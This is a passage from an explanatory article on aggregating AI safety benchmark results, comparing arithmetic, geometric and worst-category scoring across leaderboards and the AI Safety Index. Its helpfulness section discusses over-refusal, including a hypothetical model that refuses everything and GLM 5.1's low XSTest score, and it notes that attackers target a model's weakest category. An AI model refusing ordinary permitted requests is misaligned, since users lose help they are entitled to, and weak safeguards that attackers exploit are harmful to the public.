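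Among the seven models with results on all six tests, only GPT-5.5 and Grok change order under the geometric mean of risk. The geometric mean of 100 minus risk is zero for any model with a risk score of 100 on even one test, regardless of its other results. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large both have a risk score of 100 on the virology test, so both get zero, although DeepSeek's arithmetic mean risk is 9 points lower.

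An eighth model, Qwen3.6 Max, has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its published average covers five tests instead of six. Lower scores are better, and Qwen's average of 56.3 ranks ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's six-test average of 57.7. On the five tests they share, Gemini averages 55.6 and ranks ahead of Qwen. The order of the two models therefore depends on whether Gemini's Agent Red Teaming result is counted.

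The Risk Index doesn't exactly fit any of the three questions about P and Q. Miscalibrated confidence on exam questions is not a harmful event like a successful attack, so the average of the six scores is not an expected number of harmful responses. The average measures safety only if a point matters equally on every test.

### Letter grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, grades companies instead of models. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Benchmark results such as those above are part of the evidence in only one domain, Current Harms. The reviewers weighed the indicators as they saw fit and gave each company a letter for every domain they assessed. The institute converts A+ into 4.3, A into 4.0, A− into 3.7 and so on, down to 0 for F. It then averages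 twice:

- A company's domain score is the arithmetic mean of the reviewers' grades.
- Its overall score is the arithmetic mean of its six domain scores.

Each domain therefore has a sixth of the weight, whether it has ten indicators, like Information Sharing, or four, like Existential Safety. The individual grades are confidential, and the institute publishes the domain results only as letters:

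| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | F |
| Current Harms | B− | C | C | C− | C− |
| Safety Frameworks | B− | C+ | C | D− | D− |
| Existential Safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | B | C | C− | F | D− |
| Information Sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D | D |
| Published overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

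Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as high as Z.ai's in every domain and higher in one, but Z.ai has the higher overall score. This is possible because scores that share a letter can differ. The institute seems to round down, since it gives 2.66 a C+ although a B− is worth 2.7. If so, an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

If the domain letter grades are also rounded down, they are enough to show that the geometric mean would not reorder the top three companies. With the lowest score each letter allows, Anthropic's geometric mean is at least 2.44 and OpenAI's is at least 2.05. A geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same scores, so OpenAI's is at most 2.28 and Google DeepMind's is at most 2.01. This method can't rank the other six companies, because each has at least one F. If an F counted as exactly zero, all six would have a geometric mean of zero and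 tie for last place.

Ranking companies by their lowest domain grade would tie Anthropic and OpenAI at D+, followed by Google DeepMind at D and all the others at F. The top three all score lowest on Existential Safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic's overall C+ depends partly on its B+ for sharing information, and someone concerned mainly with extreme risks might not accept that the B+ should offset the D+.

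### Letting safe categories make up for a dangerous one

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) contrasts the usual purpose of a benchmark, which is to combine performance into a single score that rewards the most capable models, with the purpose of a safety benchmark, which is to reduce risk. Strength in writing may make up for weakness in mathematics if users can choose what to ask, but a model's refusal to write insults doesn't protect anyone from the help it gives with a weapon.

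Part of this objection is about weights. If helping with a weapon does a thousand times as much damage as writing an insult, a weighted arithmetic mean can give the weapons category a thousand times the weight, and a good score on insults will then do little to offset a bad score on weapons. Equal weights are hard to defend for hazards of such different severity, whichever mean a leaderboard uses.

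A stronger objection is that adversaries change the weights. Expected harm assumes that the mix of requests is the same for every model, but people who want to cause harm can look for whatever a particular model does worst. Suppose 60% of ordinary harmful requests fall in category 1, so P responds harmfully to 8.6% of them and Q to 10%. If a share a of all harmful requests instead comes from people who target the weakest category, P's rate is

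8.6(1 − a) + 20a

while Q's stays at 10%. P is safer only if a is below about 12%. The arithmetic mean is the case where nobody targets the weakest category, and the worst-category score is the case where everyone does.

Attackers can also choose between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says in its subtitle that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If so, the weakest safeguard on any capable model matters more to the public than a company's average.

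One published index shows how much an average can forgive. The overall scores on EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which rates models on dimensions derived partly from the EU AI Act, match the arithmetic mean of four components:

| Model | Component scores | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 70.2, 98, 1.96, 80 | 62.5 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5 | 73, 96, 0, 82 | 62.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.3, 92, 2.24, 80 | 60.9 | 32.7 |

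GLM-5 gets 63 out of 100 and a grade of C despite a zero on one component. The geometric mean puts Gemini ahead of both other models, which is another demonstrated reversal. All three did extremely badly on the third component and differ there by about 2 points, so the reversal is not strong evidence that Gemini is safer. A later version of the index, on EuroSafeAI's site, shows three components. On those, the two means order only GPT-5.3 Chat and Grok 4.20 differently, and these models' averages are a third of a point apart.

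The main argument against ranking models by their worst category is that the lowest score is noisy. Suppose a model is 95% safe in each of twelve categories. With 100 prompts per category, chance alone will bring its lowest observed score down to about 91% on average. With 1,000 prompts per category, the average is about 94%. Adding categories lowers the expected minimum further, so a more thorough suite makes every model look worse. Models can be compared fairly only on the same categories with the same number of prompts in each.

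A model's worst category is also not necessarily the most dangerous one. If models are ranked by their worst category, a model that is 85% safe on defamation and 99% safe on weapons ranks below one that is 90% safe on both. Leaderboards could instead require a minimum standard in each severe category, allowing for sampling error, and average the results only for models that meet it. AILuminate's separate hazard grades already let a buyer apply a minimum standard by rejecting any system graded below Good on a chosen hazard.

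### Combining safety with helpfulness

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful response, so it would get full marks on AIR-Bench and an Excellent grade from AILuminate. It would score at least 0.60 on HELM Safety from the three refusal tests alone, close to Mistral Large's 0.67.

GLM 5.1 may be a partial example. In the 2026 results, it scored highest of the eight models on AIR-Bench (0.94) and lowest on XSTest (0.46). Excessive caution would explain both scores, but not its 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, where most of the others scored above 0.90. Some of its low XSTest score may therefore come from unsafe answers.

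One response is to combine the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers:

| | Refuses harmful | Answers harmless | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model R | 98 | 74 | 86.0 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Model S | 85 | 86 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.5 |

A model that refuses everything scores zero under the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the product, but half the maximum under the arithmetic mean. The product is the chance that a model handles one harmful and one harmless request correctly. However, these three rules rank S above R, although S complies with 15% of harmful requests and R with 2%. Taking the geometric mean of the failure rates instead would put R back ahead, with a score of 7.2 against 14.5 for S.

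A more direct approach is to state how bad each kind of mistake is. If 1% of requests are harmful, R does less total damage than S when a harmful answer is more than about 91 times as bad as a needless refusal. If 10% are harmful, the threshold is about 8 times. Someone choosing a model for a public chatbot could therefore reasonably rank R and S in the opposite order from someone choosing one for a tool used by vetted virologists.

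Evaluators differ on whether to combine a model's handling of harmful and harmless requests into one score. Scale Labs reports two scores for its benchmark FORTRESS. One is the average harmfulness of a model's responses to adversarial prompts, and the other is the share of 500 harmless prompts that the model refuses. Readers can then decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced a single Safety Index on December 1. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A single score makes models easier to rank, but two models may get the same score even if one answers too many harmful requests and the other refuses too many harmless ones.
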